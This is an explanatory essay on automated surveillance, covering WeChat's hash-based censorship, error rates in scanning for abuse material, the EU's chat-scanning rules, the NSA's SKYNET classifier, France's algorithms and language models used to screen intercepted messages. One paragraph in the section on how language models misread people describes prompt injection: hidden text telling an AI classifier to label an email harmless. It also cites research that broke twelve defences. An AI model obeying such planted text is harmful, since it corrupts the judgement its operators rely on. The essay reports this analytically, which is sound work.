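Intelligence agencies rarely let outsiders test their filters, but Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, found a way to test the filter in WeChat, a messaging service owned by the Chinese company Tencent, without access to the company's servers. WeChat censors accounts registered to phone numbers in mainland China. *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) describes how its system extracts text from pictures and compares each whole picture with a blacklist. If the system classes a file as politically sensitive, it adds the file's MD5 hash to a list. It can then block later copies immediately by their hash, without repeating the slow analysis.

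The researchers wanted to know whether WeChat also analysed files that people outside China sent to each other. They couldn't observe this directly, because WeChat delivered those files normally. So they set up one group chat in which every account had a Canadian phone number, and a second that included an account with a mainland Chinese number. They sent a sensitive file to the first chat and then to the second. If WeChat blocked it at once there, its hash was probably already on the list. Each test needed a file that nobody had sent on WeChat before, so they added random data to a cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel Peace Prize winner, and random characters to a document about the banned Falun Gong movement.

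The researchers ran the tests on three days in November and December 2019. WeChat immediately blocked all three documents that had first passed through the Canadian chat. It had blocked none of the more than 100 new documents sent straight to a Chinese account. The results for pictures were less clear-cut, because WeChat could sometimes recognise a sensitive picture the first time it was sent. It blocked 49 of 60 pictures sent straight to the Chinese account and all 60 that had gone through the Canadian chat first. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

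A second experiment didn't rely on statistics. The researchers made 20 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one sensitive and one harmless picture with the same MD5 hash. They sent the sensitive pictures only in the Canadian chat and the harmless ones only in the chat with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures. When the researchers repeated the test with new pairs but didn't send the sensitive pictures, WeChat blocked none of the harmless ones. The only plausible explanation is that WeChat had analysed the Canadian users' pictures and added their hashes to a blocklist.

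In ten trials, half of them with a Belgian account, the researchers sent a sensitive document and withdrew it immediately. WeChat still blocked the document an hour later in the chat with the Chinese account.

This is unusually strong evidence about a secret filter because anyone could have repeated the tests. But it concerns a company's censorship and does not establish that Chinese intelligence agencies received the files. The researchers also couldn't tell whether Tencent linked the hashes to the people who sent the files, or how long it had been doing this.

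### How often scans of private messages err

The best published figures on errors come from companies that search messages for child sexual abuse material and report what they find. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) includes figures from five companies for 2023 and 2024. Human reviewers at Google rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024 (0.54%), compared with 1.14% in 2023.

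Judging new pictures is much harder than recognising known ones. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported that 13% of its automatic flags in 2024 were wrong, down from 20% in 2023. The figure covers classifiers for both new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, so it doesn't measure image recognition alone. Image models have also improved since 2024. Even so, the gap between Google and Yubo is consistent with the difference in difficulty.

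Meta's error rate of 0.12% is lower than Google's but measures something different. Meta acted on 1.5 million items from EU users in 2024 and restored about 1,800 after appeals, so the rate does not count mistakes that users never appealed. The restored items make up 2.3% of the 76,900 items whose removal users appealed. Neither figure is the true error rate, which could be higher or lower than 2.3%. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

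All these percentages describe precision. The companies gave no figures for recall, so the report doesn't show how much material their systems missed. The material is also extremely rare among the items scanned. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items among 9.6 billion worldwide in 2024, roughly one in 370,000. When real matches are this rare, even a tiny error rate per picture can produce many false ones.

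Police figures look far worse. Companies send their reports to police through an American clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Irish police confirmed abuse material in 852 of 4,192 reports (20.3%) and marked 471 (11.2%) as false positives. German federal police found that about 48% of the reports they received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. My Privacy Blog, which opposes the scanning, cites both sets of figures.

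A report that reveals no crime is not always a mistake by the software, though critics often treat it as one. In Ireland, 2,869 reports fell into neither group. A picture may be illegal in the United States but not in Germany, or police may lack the information to decide. Some reports also begin with a complaint from a user rather than a scan. The companies' figures, however, can understate mistakes, because a correct hash match shows only that a picture is on the list. The police figures are more relevant to somebody whose photographs reach the police, and they suggest that a large share of reports concern people against whom no offence can be shown.

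### Scanning on the device

All of these techniques need a readable picture, and end-to-end encryption hides pictures from anyone tapping the cable and from the company that carries them. Client-side scanning avoids this by moving the filter to the phone. Before the app encrypts a picture, it computes a hash and compares it with the hashes of known images. If it finds a match, the app can block the picture or send a report. Everything else is sent encrypted as before.

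Supporters argue that this scanning finds known abuse images while revealing nothing about other messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, calls the technology for matching known images effective and privacy-preserving. The article also cites a group of cryptographers who argued in 2021 that scanning on phones amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The comparison is partly fair, because the software checks the pictures of people whom nobody suspects. But unlike with a tapped cable, no agency holds the pictures that don't match.

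Critics mainly worry that governments will widen the list. A hash doesn't reveal what the picture shows, so the hash of a protest poster looks like the hash of an abuse image. Adding the poster's hash would require no new software, and the phone's owner wouldn't notice. WeChat already uses hash lists to filter political cartoons without telling users, although its filter runs on servers rather than on phones.

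Defenders reply that outsiders can audit the list. In 2021 Apple designed an auditable list for its plan to check photographs that American users uploaded to its iCloud storage. The list would have included only hashes that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. Apple also planned to publish a code computed from the whole list, so that users could check that their phones held the same list as everyone else's. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022 and later gave the risk of wider surveillance as one of its reasons.

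Such audits would make it hard to add political images in secret, but a government could still pass a law that openly requires adding them. Audits also work much less well for classifiers, which contain a very large set of numbers instead of a list of banned pictures. Auditors could test a classifier on sample pictures, but they couldn't check every picture it might flag. The reply is therefore fairly strong when the software looks only for known images and much weaker when it also looks for new ones. Searching for new images is one of the things EU governments are now arguing about.

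### The EU's message-scanning rules

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging companies to scan private messages. From August 2021, a temporary exception let them search voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted against prolonging it, by 311 votes to 228 (*Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*). The exception lapsed on 3 April.

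The governments of the member states then revived the law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026), they could not extend a law that had already expired, so they put forward almost the same text as a new one. The new law took effect in the summer and runs until 3 April 2028. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Companies may scan other messages but don't have to.

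The Commission proposed permanent rules, which critics call "Chat Control", in May 2022, and negotiations have continued since. The original proposal would have covered encrypted messages. By late November 2026, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable described by the anoni.net community. The Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Its negotiators had also secured a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted messages.

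That agreement is now in doubt. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan on users' devices. Breyer (2026), a prominent opponent of the plan, wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists had urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning altogether. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules stay in force, including the exemption for encrypted messages.

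## Classifiers and language models that look for unknown suspects

As well as lists of addresses and keywords, agencies use software that scores phones, people or messages by how closely they fit a pattern. The lists miss a plotter whose address is unknown and who avoids the obvious words, but such a person may still stand out by travelling an unusual route or contacting people in an unusual order.

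Much of this software consists of classifiers, like those that look for rifles in pictures. To build one for phones, developers need labelled examples, such as phones that belonged to couriers and phones that presumably belonged to ordinary people. They describe each phone by measurements called features, such as the number of cell towers it used in a month. The training program works out which combinations of features separate the two groups, and the agency sets a threshold for the classifier's scores, as it would with pictures.

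A classifier of this kind finds people whose behaviour resembles the examples, whatever the reason. It may pick out lorry drivers, for example, because they use many cell towers, as couriers do.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked NSA slides dated June 2012, describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers from how they used their phones. NSA staff started with seven phone identities (each a phone number paired with a SIM card) that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find similar phones among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

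The staff used 80 features drawn from metadata. One was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, because the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users. The staff chose not to trace calls outwards from known suspects, so a courier who had never phoned a suspect could still get a high score.

The first classifier averaged the features of the seven known couriers and scored other phones by their distance from that average. To test it, the staff left out one courier, computed the average from the other six, and compared the omitted courier's score with those of random Pakistani phones. They repeated this for each courier.

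The staff then tried a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, such as whether it used more than a certain number of towers. The staff trained the forest on the remaining couriers and 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. Finally, they added training examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

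*SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a copy of the slides released by the American Civil Liberties Union, shows the results legibly. The false-positive rates below apply at a threshold that misses half the couriers, and the third column multiplies each rate by 55 million. "Known targets" are phones already under NSA surveillance.

| Method | Ordinary phones wrongly matched | Same rate applied to 55 million phones | Known targets in the top 100 scores | Known targets in the top 500 |
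|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Average of the couriers | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 | 21 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* drew attention to the figure of 99,000. Even a rate as low as 0.18% produces a large number when applied to a whole country's phones.

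The rates are also uncertain because they are based on so few phones. Half of seven couriers is three or four phones, so one more success or failure would have changed the result noticeably, and 0.008% of the 100,000 ordinary phones in the test is eight. The extra examples may also be wrong, since a phone number in a report about couriers may not belong to a courier. The staff chose those numbers partly for their travel patterns, so the classifier may have learned what NSA analysts found interesting. On one measure the extra examples made the results slightly worse, as the couriers left out of training ranked a little lower on average.

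The 21 known targets among the top 500 are better evidence that the scores helped identify targets, since a random selection of 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. But the extra training examples came from the NSA's own reports and may have included some of those targets. If the staff didn't remove them from the ranking, the classifier was partly finding phones it had been trained on. The slides call the result "hopefully indicative" of good performance, which seems about right.

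The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and also records that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who meets militants has to travel rather like their couriers. The classifier worked in the narrow sense that it found courier-like behaviour, but it had no feature that could distinguish a journalist's reasons for travelling from a courier's.

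Critics of SKYNET mostly accepted the algorithm but objected to the data. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reported the criticism that random forests are a good method, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise added that using so few examples could make the results look better than they were. Seven couriers who served the same leaders might well share habits that other couriers lack.

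The title of that article makes a much stronger accusation. The Benton Institute's summary, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, begins with a former CIA and NSA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". The remark is evidence that metadata played a part in lethal strikes, but neither it nor the slides show that a SKYNET score selected anybody for one. A separate NSA overview, which the ACLU released as *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" as a stage alongside the automated analysis, so analysts apparently sorted the results, though it is unknown how carefully they did so.

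### LEVITATION and suspicious downloads

Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, looked for unknown suspects by tracking which files people downloaded. CBC News published the agency's leaked 2012 slides on the programme, LEVITATION, in January 2015. The system recorded 10 to 15 million uploads and downloads a day from free file-sharing sites. Most were of no interest, and the slides include a joke about having to filter out episodes of the television series *Glee*.

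Analysts had a list of web addresses that led to suspicious documents, such as bomb-making instructions. When somebody downloaded one of these documents, the system recorded that person's internet address. Analysts could then look up other traffic from that address in the hours before and after, and perhaps find the person's name through a Facebook or Google account.

This left about 350 "interesting" downloads a month, or roughly one in a million. The agency credited the programme with finding a hostage video from a previously unknown target and a document on al-Qaeda's hostage strategy in North Africa. The figure counts downloads that interested the agency, not terrorists, and a researcher studying extremism would download the same manuals. It also doesn't show how many suspects the system missed. LEVITATION found unknown people through documents that somebody had already identified, so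 it was closer to a list of known files than to SKYNET's classifier.

### France's algorithms

France has a law specifically about software that searches for unknown suspects. Parliament introduced "the algorithm", as the French call it, in July 2015 as an experiment against terrorism and made it permanent in 2021. It scans metadata, which the French call "connection data", as it passes through operators' networks.

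In the published descriptions, these algorithms are closer to XKEYSCORE's combined rules than to SKYNET. France's parliamentary intelligence committee, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), examined the parameters of some of them and described a fixed series of instructions based on the agencies' operational experience. People write down what looks suspicious, so the software doesn't have to infer it from seven examples. A bad rule can still match innocent people.

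Only a service under the prime minister may run the software, and the intelligence agencies can't see the data going through it. The service must immediately destroy any data that doesn't match. A match produces an anonymous alert, and an agency must apply to have the person identified. The oversight body, the National Commission for the Control of Intelligence Techniques (CNCTR), gives an opinion, and the prime minister or a delegate decides. The agency must then destroy the data within 60 days. To tap the person's phone, it must apply again under the ordinary rules.

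Vincent Mazauric, the CNCTR's president, explained the commission's approach to two parliamentary committees in September 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 94*, 2025). He wanted algorithms that were neither so broad that they threatened people's privacy nor too narrow, and said that one producing a single alert every six months might not be necessary. He denied that the technique was mass surveillance, saying that each algorithm compares a defined group of people, rather than the whole population, with certain behavioural signals, but he could not give a precise example. He warned that the commission had only fourteen case officers for about 100,000 surveillance requests of all kinds a year.

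At that hearing, Mazauric said six algorithms were authorised and five were running. By May 2026, the parliamentary delegation had counted eight started since 2017, six of them still running, and Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) also reported six in service that June. Each algorithm takes about eighteen months to design. The delegation found that some had not produced the results the agencies hoped for, but thought it too early to draw firm conclusions. Its account doesn't give the number of alerts, identifications or foiled plots, so readers can't tell whether the successful algorithms found anybody important.

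The main legal fight has been over full web addresses. An address shows which site somebody contacted, which is metadata, but it may also contain the title of an article or the words typed into a search engine. Parliament allowed algorithms to use these addresses in 2021. In June 2025 it was about to extend the use of algorithms to organised crime when the campaign group La Quadrature du Net argued in its *Contribution extérieure* (2025) that the extension and several other parts of the bill were unconstitutional. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension. It also struck down the existing permission to use web addresses, because analysing them on a large scale could reveal what people were reading and writing, and the law did not limit this analysis enough. Mazauric said no algorithm had yet used the permission.

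Parliament restored both powers in August 2026, with more conditions. *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026) allows algorithms to look for terrorism, foreign interference, threats to national defence, and serious drug and arms trafficking and related money laundering. They may use a full web address only when strictly necessary and only if the address leads to material connected with the threat, probably serves people involved in it, or has technical features that reveal it. The Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a committee report on the bill, gives search-engine requests containing revealing keywords as an example of addresses that probably serve people involved in a threat. This is very similar to the NSA's rule for people in Kabul who searched for "jihad".

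The CNCTR now has 30 days to examine a new algorithm, or 45 if the algorithm uses web addresses. It previously had 72 hours. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the agency must report how many alerts the algorithm produced and how relevant they were. The NSA's critics wanted the same information about SKYNET, but the French public won't see it either. On 1 July 2029 the permitted purposes will return to terrorism alone unless Parliament changes the law again.

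The parliamentary delegation, like Mazauric, rejects the term mass surveillance. It argues that the system builds no lasting database and does not reveal the activities of large numbers of identifiable people. These are real protections, and the published documents on SKYNET and LEVITATION show neither of them. But the software must still test the connections of people whom nobody suspects. The law covers data "passing through" operators' networks and leaves the parameters to a secret authorisation, so outsiders cannot check Mazauric's account of how narrow the defined groups are.

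### Searching by meaning

SKYNET and the French algorithms work mainly on metadata, which computers have long been able to count and compare. Language models make it practical to analyze the content of messages in a similar way.

The simplest way to search by meaning uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. Training makes the lists for paired texts more similar and the lists for unrelated texts less similar.

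Suppose, for simplicity, that a model represented each text with only two numbers. An analyst searches for "buying explosives", which the model turns into (0.8, 0.6). A message asking for "forty kilos of the stuff that goes bang" becomes (0.6, 0.8). The software compares them by multiplying the two first numbers, multiplying the two second numbers, and adding the results: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The highest possible score here is 1, so this is a close match, although the message contains neither search word. A message that calls a concert "the bomb" becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and scores 0 against the same search.

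Embeddings deal with several problems that defeat keyword lists. Spelling matters less, so "mojahadeen" and "mojahedeen" should have similar embeddings. A model trained on many languages can match an English query with a Portuguese message, and it should place Marta's order for *doze bombas* nearer to plumbing than to terrorism. An analyst can also use a whole intercepted message as the query to find others like it. SKYNET's first classifier worked in much the same way, with the average courier in place of the known message.

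But texts usually get similar embeddings because they are about the same subject, so news reports about bombs and warnings to the police may still score as highly as a bomb-maker's instructions. Code words also remain a problem, because a message that calls a bomb "the cake" will probably get an embedding similar to those of messages about birthdays.

Embeddings also complicate the claim that an agency deletes what it doesn't need. John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that a program could reconstruct 92% of short texts (about a sentence or two) exactly from their embeddings. An agency that deleted Marta's email to her sister but kept the email's embedding might still be able to recover most of it.

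### A judgement on every message

An analyst can also give a language model a message and an instruction, such as "Does the sender appear to be obtaining equipment for a nuclear programme? Answer yes or no." This requires no labelled examples, so an agency that knows of only seven couriers, or none, can still have a classifier the same day. The analyst can look for something else by rewriting the instruction.

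A language model would help Marta because it can distinguish twelve pumps for a dairy from pumps for an enrichment plant, and could drop the match before anybody opens it. It might also flag a conversation in which two men discuss a cake but arrange to collect it at night from a chemical warehouse. Models can also translate and summarise, so an analyst who can't read 500 emails in Pashto could read a page about them in English. This matters because agencies leave so many of their matches unopened.

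An agency could also use these tools to search for things too vague for a keyword list, such as messages that express anger at the government or senders who seem likely to join a protest. Hiring people to read everything would cost too much. The limits of keyword lists and the cost of human readers used to restrict what a government could look for, whatever the law allowed.

Screening messages with a language model now costs little. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose each message has 50 tokens, the instructions add 150, and the answer takes five. A million messages then require 200 million tokens of reading and 5 million of writing. Google's 2025 list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, was $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, so the job would cost $22. The same job would cost $675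 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that Anthropic priced at $3 and $15. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 2,800 hours.

Classifying every message on a cable would be expensive even at the lower price of $22 per million messages. The bearers that GCHQ described carry 10 gigabits a second. If 1% of that were readable messages of 200 bytes each, one bearer would carry 5.4 billion messages a day, and classifying them all would cost about $119,000 a day. An agency with its own computers might pay less, but it would still make sense to discard most of the traffic using address lists, simple rules and embeddings, and run the language model only on what remains. Agencies keep their designs secret, so the idea that any of them filters messages this way is a guess based on cost.

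### What is known about agencies' language models

The most detailed reporting concerns Israel. In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, much of it material from Palestinians under Israeli occupation. Commercial models were trained mainly on written standard Arabic, and the unit wanted one that could handle the dialects people use when they talk and text. The model was meant to work like a chatbot, answering analysts' questions about the people under surveillance.

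The evidence that the project existed is fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that the model worked. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist who said he had led the project, described it in a public lecture in 2024. He said the team had tried to gather all the Arabic text the state had ever obtained. According to the journalists' sources, the model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the unit had begun to use it. The army said it used various methods to stop terrorism but could not discuss specific tools.

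Training a model this way gives an agency a reason to store the messages of uninvolved people. A conversation about a cousin's wedding wouldn't help a filter find militants, but a model needs thousands of conversations like it to learn how people in Gaza speak, because ordinary talk is better for learning the dialect. Models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, which would include these messages.

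There is less public evidence about American and British agencies. The same Guardian article reported that the CIA used a chatbot to analyse published, or open-source, material, and that Britain's intelligence agencies were developing their own language models, also with open-source data. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers. The company said that agencies at the highest level of national security already used the models, and that they were better than its ordinary models at languages and dialects important to those agencies. Anthropic's terms restricted some kinds of surveillance, and such restrictions were later disputed.

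It is reasonable to infer that the NSA and GCHQ run language models over some of the messages they intercept in bulk, though none of the evidence above proves it. Both agencies have the messages, the computers and more matches than their analysts can open, and the NSA was already converting speech to text twenty years ago. People who cite announcements that an agency uses a model for "intelligence analysis" as proof that machines read messages on a mass scale overstate the evidence, because the phrase could equally describe summarising newspapers.

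### Where language models misread people

Translation mistakes can put innocent people under suspicion. The Associated Press (AP) reported in February 2025 on the Israeli army's use of commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the software had confused an Arabic word for the grip of a rocket launcher with the word for payment, and that the person checking the translation missed the error at first. The officer had also found a spreadsheet listing about 1,000 school pupils taking their final exams, which was attached to several people's files as incriminating evidence.

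An agency also can't assume that a model which translates a dialect well will judge its speakers fairly. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements by imaginary defendants, some in African American English and some in standard American English, and asked for a verdict, although the statements had nothing to do with any crime (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. The study used models that are now old, and nobody has published a comparable test of an intelligence agency's system.

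Irony is hard to detect because it can depend on facts that aren't in the message. In *SarcasmBench* (2024), Yazhou Zhang and colleagues found that general language models did worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller models trained specifically for it. Newer models interpret text much better, but they can't recover a fact that the agency never intercepted. For example, "I'm going to kill my brother" may be a joke only because both people know he ate the last slice of pizza, which they may have discussed in another app or in person.

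People can also write messages to fool the model. A smuggler might add a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to classify the email as harmless. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against these and related attacks. They broke all twelve, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. They refined their attacks by trying repeatedly and watching the results, which a smuggler can't do with a secret filter. The smuggler could practise on a commercial model instead and hope the agency's is similar. Sending thousands of strangers a message designed to look like a plot would be easier still, and would leave the agency's analysts to work out which recipients to investigate.

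## From an automatic match to surveillance of a person

An agency makes several decisions between an automatic match and continuing surveillance of a person. An analyst looks at a list of matches, opens some and assesses their contents. If one seems important, the analyst searches for other accounts belonging to the people involved and for the people they contact. The analyst may then nominate a new selector, such as an email address, and colleagues check whether the law allows the agency to use it. Once they approve it, the system collects messages to and from that address until somebody removes the selector.

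The analyst who opened Marta's order ruled it out early because it concerned a dairy. Suppose the same list contained an email from Tomas, an invented trader in Dubai, asking the Istanbul supplier for forty vacuum pumps and for customs papers that described them as bakery equipment. The analyst would want to know who Tomas was buying for.

### Which matches analysts open

GCHQ's analysts never opened most matches, even those tied to known targets. They sorted the messages to decide which would be most useful, a process the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament called "triage". In the complex searches, they ranked the entries in an index by likely intelligence value, then opened a tiny percentage.

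The committee accepted that the matches would inevitably include some innocent people's messages, so it considered the choice of which ones to open critical. It concluded that analysts deliberately select only the communications of suspected criminals or national security targets. That conclusion is easier to accept for address matching than for complex searches, which exist partly to find people nobody has identified yet and so may require an analyst to open a stranger's email to find out whether the stranger is a threat.

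BND staff screened the stored matches by hand and passed on an average of 260 a day to the departments that wanted them, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*. Besides judging relevance, they checked whether the automatic filter had let through messages involving Germans or people in Germany, and whether a message belonged to the "core of private life", the most intimate matters, which the German constitution protects. If a message involved somebody with a legal right to refuse to give evidence, such as a lawyer, they could use it only if its value outweighed the need for confidentiality. The government itself said that the protection for private life had no practical effect before this manual stage, so the software could store an intimate conversation before anyone had checked it.

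Metadata often leads analysts to the content they open. In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined thirteen cases in which GCHQ had used bulk interception. Seven involved only metadata, six involved both metadata and content, and none involved content alone. GCHQ told Anderson that metadata had almost always been crucial in making content available to an analyst. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, metadata helped locate the hostages within 72 hours, and intercepted content then showed that their lives were in immediate danger.

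GCHQ supplied the thirteen cases, so they may not be typical. Anderson's team saw documents from the time and questioned staff about nine of the cases. The campaign group Liberty (2021) objected that the need for security clearance had largely limited the choice of reviewers to people with current or recent ties to the state. That is a reasonable concern about the review's overall verdict on bulk powers, but it casts less doubt on a simple count of which cases used metadata. The count also fits the parliamentary committee's earlier finding that GCHQ valued bulk interception mainly for the metadata.

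### Following a target's contacts

Contact chaining starts with a target's phone number or address and finds everyone who has communicated with it. Those people are one hop from the target, and the people they have communicated with are two hops away.

The National Research Council illustrates the method with an example about Somali pirates. An analyst displays everyone who exchanged calls with a known pirate, A, in the past 18 days. The analyst does the same for B, another target who often talks to A, and notices three people who have been in contact with both. One of the three, C, is also in contact with other known pirates, so C may connect the networks in which A and B operate.

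Analysts rule out many of the people they find this way. The council's examples are a car mechanic, an IT help desk and an automated weather report. But a mechanic who repairs cars for the whole gang would have much the same contacts as C. An analyst can't tell the two apart from the diagram of calls and has to find out whose number it is or what the callers discuss.

The number of people also grows quickly with each hop. If every phone has 50 contacts and none of them overlap, one hop reaches 50 people, two hops reach 2,500 and three reach 125,000. Real contacts overlap, which lowers these totals, but a busy help desk can add thousands of people in one hop.

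Chaining can also find a target's new phone or account, because people who change their number usually keep talking to the same people. The software searches two hops from the old number for a number that communicates with many of the same contacts. If Tomas gave up his email address, a new address that wrote to the same supplier, shipping agent and bank might be his, but it might also be his business partner's. The council explains that this method needs metadata collected in bulk, because when the agency collects the new address's metadata, nobody has yet connected that address with the target.

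An agency could instead collect the communications of everyone known to be in contact with Tomas and wait for his new address to appear. The council calls this "reverse targeting" and notes that it raises extra privacy concerns, because the agency is interested in these people only for their contact with the target. US law and policy forbid it under some surveillance powers.

Analysts also use contact data to sort people instead of messages. After a bombing, investigators may have a long list of phone numbers and email addresses, usually without names. Analysts check each against the agency's databases to see whether it belongs to a known target, is connected to one, or shows other signs of danger. They may clear some people this way as quickly as they incriminate others. Anderson described how GCHQ used both metadata and content to help sort about 1,600 leads after attacks in France.

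### The test for a new target

To keep collecting from Tomas's account, the analyst has to justify making him a target. The best-documented test comes from Section 702, the American law on collecting foreigners' communications. The NSA's *Procedures Used by the National Security Agency for Targeting Non-United States Persons* (2021) set three conditions. The target must not be a "US person", which mainly means a citizen or permanent resident. The NSA must reasonably believe the target is outside the United States. It must also expect the target to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information about a subject the government has certified.

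The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the list of subjects every year. The approved subjects are foreign governments and related bodies, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the international drug trade.

Analysts judge a person's nationality and location from the lead that drew their attention to the person, information already in the agencies' databases, and technical information that is mostly redacted in the published text. If they have no specific information about nationality, they presume that a person who is abroad, or whose location they don't know, is not American. They drop this presumption if there is evidence to the contrary.

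The analyst must have a "particularized and fact-based" expectation that a target will provide intelligence, so a general suspicion is not enough. The analyst explains this expectation in writing and cites the report or intercepted message that indicates where the person is. Before approval, somebody checks that the citation is there. According to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, an official guide published shortly before the law was due to expire in 2026, three specially trained analysts review every proposal. The Justice Department also reviews a record of every targeting decision.

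Tomas would probably meet this test, since he is abroad and his false customs description suggests that he knows something about a weapons programme. Marta could meet it too, even if nobody suspected her of wrongdoing. Her pump order alone shouldn't be enough, but if an analyst had specific evidence that the supplier told her about its other customers, she would be a foreigner abroad who was likely to receive information about weapons proliferation.

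Critics object that the test requires too little. *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026), from the American campaign group Restore the Fourth, says that a target need not be involved in terrorism or crime, or be an agent of a foreign power, and that no court reviews the individual decisions. Both points are correct. The court approves the procedures and the intelligence topics, and the Justice Department reports violations to it, including cases where the NSA had too little reason to expect intelligence from a foreigner it targeted.

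The case for a low threshold is that agencies gather foreign intelligence to inform governments, and the people who have the information are often innocent. A foreign minister's secretary may know a country's negotiating position without breaking any law. Requiring agencies to suspect wrongdoing would rule out much of this work. But this argument is based on what a government wants to know, and it gives the secretary no reason to think the surveillance is fair.

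At the time of the parliamentary committee's investigation, British analysts had to meet a different test. They had to connect the target with one of the purposes a minister had approved and explain why the intrusion was proportionate, including how it would affect other people. A whole family may use a landline, for example, while only one person uses an email account. GCHQ handled this internally and kept a record for auditors. But to target somebody in Britain through bulk interception, it needed a minister to sign a specific authorisation naming the person.

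### How many people are targets

The United States had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up by a fifth from 291,824 the year before. The figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. The number has almost quadrupled since 2013, when the official estimate was 89,138. ODNI says its statistics can change for many reasons, including world events, new technology and shifts in what the government wants to know. The new drugs category may explain some of the latest increase.

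The estimate counts targets, and ODNI's definition of a target includes a group, an organisation or a foreign power, so one target may represent many people. A target may also use several phone numbers and email addresses, and the NSA must make a separate decision about each of these selectors.

Other parts of the same surveillance law require a court to find probable cause, generally that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Far fewer people are targets under those parts than under Section 702. ODNI estimated 606 in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because those parts cover different situations, including surveillance of people inside the United States, but it suggests how hard it would be to apply the stricter test to every Section 702 target. The Congressional Research Service says the government will generally have to apply that test once the court's current approval expires,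 unless Congress restores Section 702.

### When collection stops

After approving a target, the NSA has to keep checking whether the person is still a foreigner outside the United States. It routinely checks electronic communications for signs that somebody is using the account from inside the country. Analysts also check the content, where they might find a message about a planned trip to Chicago, but only as far as their intelligence priorities allow. Agencies leave many messages unopened, so analysts might not read the one about Chicago until after the trip.

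If the NSA finds that a target is in the United States or is a US person, it must stop collecting from all of that target's accounts without delay and report the mistake or change to the Justice Department within five business days. It can then consider whether another part of the law would allow the surveillance to continue.

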